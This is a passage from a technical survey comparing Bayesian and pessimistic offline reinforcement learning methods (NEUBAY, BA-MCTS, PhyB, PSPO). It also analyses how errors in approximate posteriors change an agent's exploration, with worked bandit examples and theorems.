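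Pessimism guards against overestimation, a serious problem in offline learning. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated. If 100 unseen actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. An online learner would try the action and discover the error. An offline learner cannot do this during training, and it may use the inflated value to estimate the values of other actions. An exact posterior would account for this uncertainty, but a learned approximation may not.

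Pessimism also has theoretical support. When the data cover only part of the environment, pessimistic algorithms can guarantee a level of performance in every environment the data haven't ruled out. The Bayesian objective is only to perform well on average under a prior, and it may be impossible to tell from the data whether that prior is right for unseen actions. Where a failure could cause injury or permanent damage, a designer may reasonably prefer the worst-case guarantee.

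Worst-case planning can be too cautious, however, and some methods use a level of pessimism between the average and the worst case. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, draw $N$ models and keep the $k$ that predict the lowest value for an action. They weight each one in proportion to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$, where $q_i$ is model $i$'s predicted value. If two models predict 1 and 2 and $\lambda = 1$, the weighted value is 1.27, compared with a plain average of 1.5 and a worst case of 1. A smaller $\lambda$ moves the result towards the worst case, and a larger $k$ makes the method less pessimistic.

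Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how far the method can overestimate the true return, but the bound is tight only if the sampled models are likely to include the true one. They also report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. The method weights models by how bad an outcome they predict, not by how well they explain events after deployment, and its policy depends only on the current state. Caution is therefore adjustable, but the agent can't become less cautious as it learns.

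### When the data cover one arm

The two objectives differ more sharply in Ni and colleagues' two-armed bandit, where the logs cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. In a worst-case plan, the unseen arm never pays, so even an agent with memory would have no reason to try it. Similarly, a large enough penalty for uncertainty makes the agent choose the logged arm on all 100 pulls, whatever the other arm would have paid.

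This caution can lower the expected total reward. Suppose every success rate for the unseen arm is equally likely, and an agent pulls it ten times, keeps it if at least five pulls succeed, and otherwise switches to the recorded arm. The agent's expected total is about 60, compared with 50 for staying with the recorded arm and 62.5 for an agent that knew both success rates. Relative to staying with the recorded arm, this plan loses 5 if the unseen arm never succeeds and gains about 40 if it succeeds nine times in ten.

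These figures depend on a prior that cannot be tested against the logs. Ghosh and colleagues remark that if the driver's logs contained no trips on side streets, adaptation should bring no improvement over staying on the main roads. The bandit agent did benefit from trying an arm that was missing from its data. The difference is in the hypotheses each agent considers. The bandit's reward models happened to give widely different predictions for the unseen arm, and some predicted that it was better. If all of them had predicted a low reward, a Bayesian agent would have ignored that arm too.

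### Coverage ratios

Ni and colleagues also compare the objectives mathematically, using a measure of how well the data cover the places a policy would visit. Let $d_M(s,a)$ be the total variation distance between model $M$ and the true environment $M^*$, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$. The coverage ratio is

$$C(\pi, M) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\pi \text{ in } M}\big[d_M(s,a)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,D}\big[d_M(s,a)^2\big]}$$

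The numerator measures the model's error where the policy would go, and the denominator measures its error on the data. When the ratio is high, a model can look accurate on the data and still predict poorly where the policy would go.

The robust coverage ratio is the highest value of $C$ over all models in the set. The Bayesian ratio averages the numerator and the denominator over the posterior before dividing. Suppose one model has a numerator of 0.02 and a denominator of 0.01, while another fits the data perfectly but is wrong elsewhere, with a numerator of 0.5 and a denominator of 0. The second model makes the robust ratio infinite. If their posterior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the Bayesian ratio is $0.068/0.009 \approx 7.6$. Ni and colleagues prove that the Bayesian ratio never exceeds the robust one when both are taken over the posterior's support.

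Their main theorem is about the difference in true return between the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_B$ and the worst-case policy $\pi_R$. For a constructed case, they show that with some positive probability

$$J_{M^*}(\pi_B) - J_{M^*}(\pi_R) \;>\; K\Big(\sqrt{C_{\text{robust}}(\pi_R)} - \sqrt{\max\{C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi^*),\, C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi_B)\}}\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true environment, and $K$ is a positive number that shrinks as the dataset grows. The Bayesian policy is better whenever the expression in brackets is positive.

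The theorem shows that the inequality holds for some datasets, but it doesn't establish how common they are. The proof uses a pair of two-armed bandits and a discount factor above one half. It also assumes that the set of models is finite, that the posterior gives the true environment nonzero probability, and that every model in the posterior fits the data as well as possible. The logs must include some pulls of the poorly covered arm, because otherwise the robust ratio would be infinite.

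The proof's lower bound on the worst-case policy's loss applies to any policy that uses the data to fix its action probabilities in advance, including a Bayesian policy without memory. The theorem therefore does not show that averaging over environments is enough without memory. When Ni and colleagues removed the memory from NEUBAY, their larger Bayesian system, its average score fell on three of four groups of benchmarks and rose slightly on the other.

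### Preparing a policy to improve

In a position paper from September 2026, Ni and colleagues argue that offline learning should produce "adaptive policy priors" when a policy will keep improving after deployment. Like a Bayes-optimal policy, such a policy remembers what has happened, keeps uncertain but promising actions available and corrects itself when they fail.

Part of Ni and colleagues' argument concerns later fine-tuning, which can reinforce an action only if the policy sometimes takes it. If offline training has reduced an action's probability to 1 in 10,000, the agent will need 10,000 opportunities on average to try it once, compared with 50 if the probability is 1 in 50. They cite evidence from language models that reinforcement learning often changes how frequently a model uses behaviours it already has and seldom finds new ones.

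Critics could reply that caution should still come first, because offline value estimates are unreliable and mistakes can be dangerous. Ni and colleagues accept that some caution may be necessary and say a system can adjust the amount at deployment, but they object to caution that removes the option to learn. They also argue that planning over long imagined futures can limit overestimation, though the evidence they cite is their own work on NEUBAY.

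Another option, which may seem simpler, is to train a safe starting policy offline and leave adaptation to later online learning. Ni and colleagues agree that this is reasonable when online experience is plentiful. When it is scarce or expensive, a policy that starts out too narrow may not get enough of it to recover.

Many offline methods use histories, search over plans or combine parts of different logged trajectories, so another objection is that they already adapt. Ni and colleagues answer that these methods usually stay within the behaviour in the logs. Joining two recorded routes can produce a new journey, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to test a road that no log covers.

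The proposal has had little direct testing. Ni and colleagues note that offline benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves with further interaction, and that most work on adaptability has used bandit-like problems or small modifications of existing tasks. They propose scoring agents on their total return over several episodes, both in environments that match the data and in environments that have changed since it was collected.

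The Bayesian argument is harder to make when the environment has changed since the data was collected. A posterior computed from old logs gives high probability to environments that behave like the old one. If a street has since closed, the driver can learn this by Bayes' rule only if her hypotheses allow for street closures.

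## How well do learned world models support Bayesian offline learning?

The driver could assign a probability to each of two possible worlds, one where the side street was clear and one where it was blocked. Nobody can list the possible worlds for a walking robot, so designers train an ensemble of world models on the logs and treat it as an approximate posterior. A policy can practise inside these models, but it may learn to exploit their mistakes, and most offline methods use pessimism to prevent that. Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", to work without pessimism.

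### Practising in a hundred learned worlds

NEUBAY works as follows:

1. Train 100 world models separately on the same dataset and give each the same probability.
2. Pick a moment in a recorded trajectory and feed the history up to that moment into the agent's memory.
3. Draw one model at random and let the policy act in it. The resulting imagined trajectory is called a rollout.
4. Stop at the end of the episode, or earlier if the models disagree too much about the current state and action.
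5. Update the policy network (the actor) and the network that estimates values (the critic) on a mixture of recorded and imagined experience, then go back to step 2.

Each rollout uses one drawn model throughout. Many earlier methods switched to a random model at every step, which removes the agent's reason to learn which model it is in. Suppose half the models have a slippery floor and half a dry one. The agent can learn to slow down after a skid if the floor stays the same, but not if the floor changes at random with every step, because a skid then gives no information about the next step. The epistemic POMDP also has an unknown but fixed environment.

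To use such evidence, the agent must remember it for up to 1,000 steps, which is too long for standard recurrent networks. The actor and critic therefore each use a newer kind of recurrent encoder, built from linear recurrent units. These encoders learn much more slowly than the rest of the network because a tiny change to their parameters can have a large effect by the end of a long history.

The stopping rule measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' average predictions. Ni and colleagues calculate this for every state and action in the dataset and set the threshold at a quantile of the results. The default is the maximum, so a rollout stops only when disagreement exceeds its highest value on the data. The agent receives no penalty when this happens, and the critic estimates the value of the rest of the trajectory. MOReL, an earlier pessimistic method, instead treats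 that point as a dead end with a large negative reward.

An agent has most to gain from exploring where the models disagree, but this rule ends its imagined experience when the disagreement gets too large. Beyond that point, the agent depends on the critic's estimate of whether exploring is worthwhile. The two-armed bandit did not have this problem because its rollouts always ran to the end.

### Why long rollouts reduce overestimated values

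Because the critic learns partly from its own estimates, an overestimated value can spread to the actions that lead to it, and NEUBAY has no penalty to limit this. Working backwards along a rollout of $H$ steps gives the first action this target:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\, \hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H\, Q(\hat h_{t+H}, \hat a_{t+H})$$

The hats mark imagined quantities. The world model supplies the rewards in the first term, and only the second term relies on the critic. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the critic overestimates the last value by 20, the error adds 19.0 to the target after 5 steps, 10.5 after 64 and 1.5 after 256.

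Short rollouts have a further problem, which Ni and colleagues take from a 2024 analysis by Sims and co-authors. Some states may appear only at the ends of rollouts. The critic supplies values for them but never receives a target that would correct those values. If $\epsilon$ is the critic's error at such a state and $\delta_j$ is the error in fitting the $j$-th update, the error at the start of the rollout is at most

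$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \delta_j + \gamma^H \epsilon$$

This bound compares the estimate with the policy's value inside the learned model. It leaves out the error caused by differences between the model and the real environment, which tends to grow with longer rollouts. Suppose every predicted reward is too high by $b$. Over a long rollout, these errors add up to nearly $b/(1-\gamma)$, or $100b$. A longer rollout then reduces the total error only if $100b$ is less than the critic's error of 20, so $b$ must be below 0.2.

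Model errors can also grow quickly, because each prediction starts from the previous one. NEUBAY limits this with layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features to a fixed length. Each model predicts the change in state from these features, so each change has a maximum size, and an imagined state's distance from its starting point can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. In a test on a simulated cheetah, predicted states diverged after about ten steps without layer normalisation and stayed bounded with it. Bounded predictions can still be wrong, but disagreement between the models had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual error in the same test, which made it useful for deciding when to stop predicting.

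Most methods that learn from world models use rollouts of 1 to 20 steps. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on four groups of simulated robot tasks. The locomotion tasks in D4RL and NeoRL involve running or hopping, but NeoRL's data cover a narrower range of behaviour because they come from more predictable policies. In Adroit, a robot arm manipulates objects. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The last column gives the best pessimistic method in the comparison or, for Adroit and AntMaze, the best one that also uses a world model.

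| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY as competitive with the leading pessimistic methods. That is fair for D4RL locomotion, where NEUBAY's average is lower than VIPO's only because of one dataset, hopper-medium. NEUBAY scored 54.2 on that dataset and VIPO scored 107.7, but NEUBAY averaged about one point more on the other eleven datasets. NEUBAY was well behind on the other three benchmarks.

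NEUBAY also achieved the highest mean score yet reported on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. It raised the best score from 74.1 to 91.3 on one Adroit task and from 95.5 to 106.4 on walker2d-medium, though the walker2d-medium result had a standard deviation of 23 across six training runs.

NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, such as recordings of an agent that was still learning. It was among the best on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and did reasonably well on all but one. On the 15 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3. The bandit example suggested that a Bayesian agent gains most when the data miss good actions, but the agent also needs models that predict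 the outcomes of those actions reasonably well, and narrow data may not be enough to train such models.

All these scores depend on online trials. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the encoders' learning rate and the share of recorded experience in training by measuring the finished policies' returns in the true environment. Studies of offline learning commonly tune settings this way, including those behind the methods in the comparison, so the ranking is more informative than the scores. A designer who has only the logs would need another way to choose them and might do worse.

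### Changing one part at a time

Ni and colleagues also changed individual parts of NEUBAY and remeasured the average score. For Adroit and AntMaze, the table covers only the tasks with non-zero scores, three in Adroit and four in AntMaze.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEUBAY, 100 models | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 20 models | 71.6 | 60.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
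| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Stopping threshold at the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| Stopping threshold at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Stopping threshold at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Small uncertainty penalty (0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Large uncertainty penalty (5.0) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

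The stopping threshold had the largest effect on locomotion. Lowering it keeps the agent closer to the data but also shortens the rollouts. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets. In the failed runs, the critic's estimates were far above the policies' actual returns, which supports the argument for long rollouts.

The effect of a penalty varied between datasets, which the D4RL average does not show. A suitable penalty raised the score on hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8, which would have closed the gap with VIPO. Other datasets needed a different penalty or did better without one, and in AntMaze every penalty tested seriously hurt performance. Ni and colleagues suggest adding a penalty where safety is critical, even though it did not improve the average.

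Removing the memory hurt performance most in AntMaze, while NeoRL was the only benchmark where the agent did better without it, though only slightly. One possible explanation is that narrow data produce an ensemble whose disagreements have little to do with the real environment, so the agent learns to look for evidence it will never see. The averages cannot confirm this, and they don't show that memory worked by helping the agent explore.

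The table probably overstates the importance of some parts, because Ni and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned for the full system when they changed the ensemble, threshold or penalty. They retuned only the memoryless agent, searching over the share of recorded experience, so its comparison with the full system is the fairest of the four.

### Tree search in learned models

NEUBAY's belief is implicit in its memory, whereas BA-MCTS, by Chen and colleagues, maintains an explicit one. It assigns each world model a probability, equal at the start, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. Because some models are more accurate than others in particular places, the belief can also improve predictions along the way. Weighting the models by the belief instead of equally reduced overall prediction error on 10 of 12 D4RL datasets. The error fell from 34.4 to 9.7 on hopper-medium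 but barely changed on the cheetah datasets.

BAMCP, the earlier tree search, needs simulations to pass through the same histories many times. With continuous states and actions, they would almost never do so. BA-MCTS therefore restricts the number of branches. It adds a new action at a point in the tree only if

$$\lfloor N^\alpha \rfloor \ge \text{the number of actions already there}$$

where $N$ counts the visits to that point and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred visits lead to about ten actions. A similar rule limits the possible next states, and when it doesn't allow a new one, the search returns to the stored state with the fewest visits.

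Because BA-MCTS reuses stored states, it cannot use BAMCP's shortcut of applying Bayes' rule only at the root. That shortcut works only if the mix of models among the simulations reaching a branch matches the posterior. BA-MCTS sends simulations to stored states according to visit counts, regardless of which model would have produced those states, so the mix would no longer match. It therefore draws each new state from the belief-weighted mixture of models and updates the belief at that point in the tree.

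Running this search before every real action would be slow, so BA-MCTS uses it only in training. The search chooses actions in short rollouts from recorded states, and an actor and critic learn from the results. Each rollout's starting belief comes from applying Bayes' rule to the recorded trajectory up to that state. At deployment, the policy network chooses actions from the state and history without searching.

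BA-MCTS also keeps a penalty that lowers the reward in proportion to how much the models disagree about an action's value one step ahead. Chen and colleagues argue that there may be regions where none of the models is accurate, so moving probability between them doesn't help. Removing the penalty consistently lowered average performance. They prove that, with enough simulations, the search comes close to the optimal value of the penalised problem, apart from errors in the critic's values at the ends of the branches. The proof doesn't cover how well the learned models match the real environment.

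BA-MCTS averaged 80.25 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 76.50 for MOBILE, the best of the other methods that learn a world model. Chen and colleagues got the MOBILE result by running its public code. Over half of the difference comes from hopper-random, where MOBILE scored 8.0 in their run. In Ni and colleagues' table, MOBILE scores 31.9 on that dataset and 80.0 on average, almost the same as BA-MCTS's average.

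A more controlled test used three tasks based on a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The agent had to make the plasma's temperature, rotation or pressure follow a target. Chen and colleagues started from an existing pessimistic method and added one part at a time. The average return, where 0 would be perfect tracking, improved from −71.0 to −28.0 with the belief and then to −20.6 with the search, so most of the gain came from the belief. They ran each method three times, and the test environment was a neural network trained on data from a real tokamak.

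### Regularising the posterior and the policy

Two methods from 2026 also keep a distribution over models but limit how far the policy can change. The first, posterior hybrid belief (PhyB) by Lin and colleagues, gives most weight to the models that predict the lowest values. Each policy update maximises expected return minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty combines squared distance with KL divergence. Lin and colleagues prove that an exact update never makes the policy worse under the weighted models, although a neural network can only approximate such an update.

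PhyB averaged 91.0 across 18 D4RL datasets using the same settings for each, while PMDB, an earlier method of the same kind, averaged 88.2. On a task of selling a currency holding before a deadline, PhyB scored 101.6, about the same as two existing methods, which scored 100.4 and 99.6. Replacing the weighted mixture with a single model from the pessimistic group lowered performance on all 12 datasets tested.

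It is less clear that PhyB needs to select the worst models. By default it draws ten models and keeps the five with the lowest predicted values. On three datasets that included expert behaviour, drawing five and keeping them all scored higher (119.9, 118.0 and 113.9) than the default (116.5, 112.4 and 109.4), although the weights still favoured low values.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, introduce the second method, PSPO, which has no uncertainty penalty. It weights each model $T$ by how well the model agrees with the critic on a batch of $n$ states and actions:

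$$P(T) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[Q(s_j,a_j) - \big(r(s_j,a_j) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V(s')\big)\big]^2\Big)$$

Here $V(s')$ is the critic's estimate for the next state under the current policy. A larger $\beta$ makes the weights more sensitive to disagreement with the critic.

APE-V used a similar formula but compared its value functions with rewards and states that the agent had observed. In PSPO, the next states come from the models themselves, so a model gains weight when its predictions are consistent with the critic's value estimates, which may be wrong. The critic then trains on data from the favoured models. PSPO's ten models often had the effective diversity of only one to three, even though the agent had collected no new evidence.

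Lin, Zhang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this loop to settle on a single solution. The product of three quantities must be small enough: $\beta$, the largest possible gap between the critic and a model, and the largest possible difference between two models' targets. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and both $\beta$ and the strength of the policy penalty set to 1, the product must be below about 0.0001. Both maxima are taken over every critic with values between −100 and 100, so the models would have to be almost identical. Training may still settle when the condition is not met.

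PSPO also penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour that produced the data. This discourages actions that rarely appear in the logs, so the method is still cautious despite its "pessimism-free" label. Removing the penalty lowered scores by 5 to 79 per cent, depending on the dataset, and giving the models equal weights lowered them by 2 to 68 per cent.

On the same 18 datasets, PSPO averaged 91.2, 3.0 points more than PMDB. Lin, Zhang and colleagues report a paired test with $p \approx 0.029$, but this corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. PSPO's models also predicted higher returns than its policies earned, whereas PhyB's predictions stayed below the true returns in the training run its designers show.

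PhyB and PSPO both define the return as if a new model were drawn at every step, and their policies depend only on the current state. This is close to planning in the mean MDP, where past events don't help predict what will happen next. So neither agent can correct its behaviour when the real environment differs from the average of its models.

All four methods have published scores for the same twelve D4RL locomotion datasets. The averages below for PhyB and PSPO leave out the six extra datasets in their own tests.

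| Method | Source of caution | Can adapt at deployment | Average over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | Rollouts stop where models disagree | Yes | 80.1 |
| BA-MCTS | Penalty for disagreement | Yes | 80.3 |
| PhyB | More weight on models that predict low values | No | 81.7 |
| PSPO | Policy stays close to the logged behaviour | No | 84.0 |

Small differences in this table mean little because the studies used different tuning procedures and only three to six training runs per dataset. But the two methods that allow adaptation have no visible advantage, and they should have one if adaptation mattered much on these tasks. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' suspicion that D4RL gives an agent little to adapt to. Another possible explanation is that the learned posteriors are too inaccurate for the agents to benefit from updating them.

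## How do errors in the posterior change behaviour?

An error in the posterior does harm only when it moves the agent's belief past a point where the best action changes. In the two-arm example, an agent with three pulls left should try the unknown arm only if it gives the good hypothesis a probability above about 0.46. If the exact posterior is 0.50 and the approximation is 0.45, the agent stays with the known arm and loses 0.033 in expected reward.

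### Thresholds and how they move

Compared with the known arm, each pull of the unknown arm gains 0.2 on average if it is good and loses 0.3 if it is bad. Let $p$ be the probability that it is good, and let $N$ be the number of times the agent pulls it before switching for the rest of the task. A plan breaks even when

$$p \times 0.2 \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{good}] = (1-p) \times 0.3 \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{bad}]$$

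The threshold is the lowest $p$ at which some plan breaks even. With three pulls left, under the best plan, a good arm is pulled 2.19 times on average and a bad one 1.24 times, so the threshold is 0.459.

| Pulls left | Probability of "good" needed to try the unknown arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

The threshold falls because an agent with more time can drop a bad arm early and keep a good one. At the threshold for 100 pulls, it pulls a bad arm fewer than two times on average and a good arm about 60 times. An error of 0.05 that stops exploration with three pulls left would therefore not change the first pull with ten left. Only a larger error stops exploration over a long horizon, but the agent then loses more. If the right probability is 0.50 and the agent starts at 0.03 with 100 pulls left, it earns 50, while a fully informed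 agent would expect 60.

A belief of exactly zero is worse, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a likelihood, so no evidence can raise it above zero. The agent won't try the arm, however long its horizon is. The same applies to an agent that has ruled out what its principal wants.

An ensemble can accidentally give zero probability to something the exact posterior considers possible. Suppose the exact posterior gives some possibility a probability of 5 per cent, and each member of the ensemble is an independent draw from that posterior. The probability that every member misses the possibility is 0.77 with five members, 0.36 with twenty and 0.006 with a hundred. This may be one reason why NEUBAY did worse with fewer models. Real ensembles could be less reliable than this calculation suggests, since their members share an architecture and a dataset.

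### Why some errors never get corrected

The agent with a belief of 0.45 takes the known arm, so it learns nothing about the other one. With two pulls left, its belief is still 0.45, but the threshold for trying the other arm has risen to 0.51. The mistake therefore lasts until the end of the task, and the agent's observations give no sign of it.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the unknown arm, tends to correct itself. If the exact posterior probability that the arm is good is 0.40 and the agent believes it is 0.60, the agent tries the arm when it shouldn't, but it learns from the results. One failure lowers its belief to 0.36, and it goes back to the known arm. This only works if the agent can recover from the trial, so it doesn't help if a bad arm breaks the machine.

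### Thompson sampling with approximate inference

Thompson sampling picks actions at random according to the agent's belief, so it has no sharp threshold and might seem safer. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) asked whether it still works if the approximate posterior is always close to the exact one. They measured success by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. With exact inference and standard assumptions about rewards and priors, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If regret grows linearly, the agent keeps losing reward at a roughly constant average rate.

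"Close" can mean several things. Phan and colleagues use the $\alpha$-divergence between the exact posterior $P$ and the approximation $Q$:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\Big[\Big(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big]\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which heavily penalises an approximation for missing possibilities. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which penalises it for including possibilities that have almost no probability under the exact posterior. Variational methods, which include VariBAD, usually minimise $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$.

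For any $\alpha$ above 0, a small error can make the agent explore too much forever. Suppose the agent has enough data to be almost certain which of two arms is better, but its approximation always gives the worse arm a 1 per cent chance of being better. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ never exceeds about 0.01, yet the agent keeps picking the worse arm in 1 per cent of steps. Phan and colleagues prove that such an approximation exists for every error limit above zero, provided the prior leaves some chance that the worse arm is better. Limiting $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ would prevent this, because that divergence grows without bound as the exact posterior becomes more certain.

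For any $\alpha$ below 1, the approximation can instead explore too little. In the two-arm example with a probability of 0.01 that the unknown arm is good, an exact Thompson sampler would pull that arm about once in a hundred steps at first, and would eventually identify it as good if it were. An approximation that assigns zero probability to the arm being good has a $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ of only 0.01, but an agent using it never pulls the arm. Pulling the known arm gives no information about the unknown one, so the exact posterior probability and the measured error both stay at 0.01.

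This second result requires a prior under which pulling the worse arm gives no information about which arm is better. It also requires either a prior that already favours the worse arm or a larger error. Deleting "good" would give an error of 0.69 if its probability were 0.50. Both theorems construct a harmful approximation, but they do not show that every approximation of the same accuracy is harmful. Phan and colleagues say that low regret remains possible.

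They also ran a small simulation with two arms. The average reward was 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2, but the prior means were 0.1 and 0.9. One approximation multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5 and another by 0.3. Over 1,000 runs of 100 steps, both led to higher regret than sampling from the exact posterior. Sampling from the wide approximation kept selecting arm 2 after the data had shown it to be worse. The narrow approximation led to mostly arm 2 being chosen, and at the end its posterior still didn't clearly favour either arm.

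Forced exploration can repair the second failure. At step $t$ the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $p_t$, where $p_t$ shrinks towards zero but its sum over all steps is infinite. With $p_t = 1/t$, the agent makes about 14 random choices in a million steps. Phan and colleagues prove that the average loss per step then tends to zero for any $\alpha \le 0$, even if the constant limit on the error is very large. Their proof covers independent Gaussian arms and a broader class of rewards whose prior has a density above some positive minimum everywhere, so the prior must not exclude the truth. The remedy also assumes that the agent can tolerate the losses from trying any arm at random.

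### A prior that is slightly wrong

Phan and colleagues allow a new error at every step. A milder case is an agent that starts with the wrong prior and then updates it exactly. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the damage for Thompson sampling over $H$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's prior, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two arms, the expected return changes by at most

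$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the agent's choices. Averaged over histories, the wrong prior changes the probabilities of the agent's next action by at most $2\varepsilon$, so over $H$ steps the course of events changes with probability at most $2H\varepsilon$. The other factor comes from the consequences, since a changed course of events can cause a loss of up to $B$ at each of $H$ steps. The bound holds for priors of any shape and any number of arms.

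With $H = 100$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the loss is 20 out of a possible 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 200, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100. A much better bound is impossible without further assumptions, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is close to $H^2\varepsilon/2$. Their construction has many more arms than steps, and an $\varepsilon$ much smaller than $1/H$.

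The prior matters less in very long tasks, where it often only needs to give the real environment a tiny but positive probability (a "grain of truth"). Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this is little help to a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves.

The theorem extends to other algorithms whose action probabilities change by at most $n$ times as much as the posterior does, with the bound multiplied by $n$. Thompson sampling has $n = 1$. The theorem doesn't cover a Bayes-optimal planner for any $n$, because the planner's probability of trying the unknown arm jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. In the three-pull example, lowering the prior from 0.50 to 0.45 changes the Thompson sampler's expected return by 0.003 (the bound is 0.27) and lowers the Bayes-optimal planner's by 0.033.

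If every reward is between 0 and 1, changing the prior by $\varepsilon$ changes the expected return of any fixed plan over $H$ steps by at most $\varepsilon H$. The plan that the planner chooses under the wrong prior is therefore at most $2\varepsilon H$ worse than the best plan under the correct prior, so the loss bound grows with $H$ instead of $H^2$. An abrupt change in behaviour reduces the return only slightly when the two options were nearly equal at the point where the agent switched. But this argument requires the agent to plan exactly over the whole horizon and update exactly after every step, which no large system does.

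Simchowitz and colleagues also tested agents that learn their prior from earlier tasks. Each task had six arms and ten pulls, and the arms came in two groups of three whose average rewards tended to rise and fall together. One agent learned each arm's average but treated the arms as unrelated. It could be right about every arm individually and still not know that a good result from one arm was a reason to try the others in its group. Its performance levelled off well below that of an agent with the correct prior. Another agent also learned the correlations, and after 5,000 tasks spent exploring, it performed almost as well as the agent with the correct prior.

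### Separate and joint predictions

That difference is easy to miss, because researchers usually score a model on one prediction at a time. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people predicting coin flips. The first thinks the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. The second thinks it lands the same way every time, with a two-thirds chance that it is always heads and a one-third chance that it is always tails. Both put the chance of tails on the next flip at one third, so they agree on the marginal prediction, which is a forecast for one outcome. They disagree on joint predictions, which are forecasts for several outcomes together. The first puts the chance of ten tails in a row at 1 in 59,049, while the second still puts it at one third.

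Only joint predictions over several outcomes show what an agent expects to learn. In the two-arm example, suppose one agent is certain that the unknown arm pays 45 per cent of the time, and another thinks the rate is equally likely to be 70 or 20 per cent. Both give the first pull a 45 per cent chance of success, but the certain agent gives two successes in a row a 20 per cent chance and the uncertain agent gives them 27 per cent. The certain agent has no reason to explore. Drawing a new model from an ensemble at every imagined step, which NEUBAY avoids, removes the reason to explore in the same way.

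Joint predictions can matter even for a single decision. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two of four films to a user without knowing which of two types the user is. Two of the films each suit a different type perfectly and the other type not at all, so each has a 50 per cent chance of pleasing the user. The other two each have about a 62 per cent chance. If the service picks the films with the highest individual chances, it recommends the second pair, and about 13 per cent of users will like neither film. The first pair is almost certain to include a film the user likes.

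They also bound the loss from acting on an approximate posterior. Let $d$ be the expected KL divergence from the exact joint prediction of a set of outcomes to the approximate one. If an agent makes one decision whose reward depends only on those outcomes and is between 0 and 1, then using the approximation lowers its expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$. If $d$ is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. The bound is relative to the exact posterior, so it doesn't protect against a bad prior. For bandits, Wen and colleagues prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for a form of Thompson sampling to get near-optimal regret. These results are compatible with the negative results above, because a fixed error per decision can still add up over a long run.

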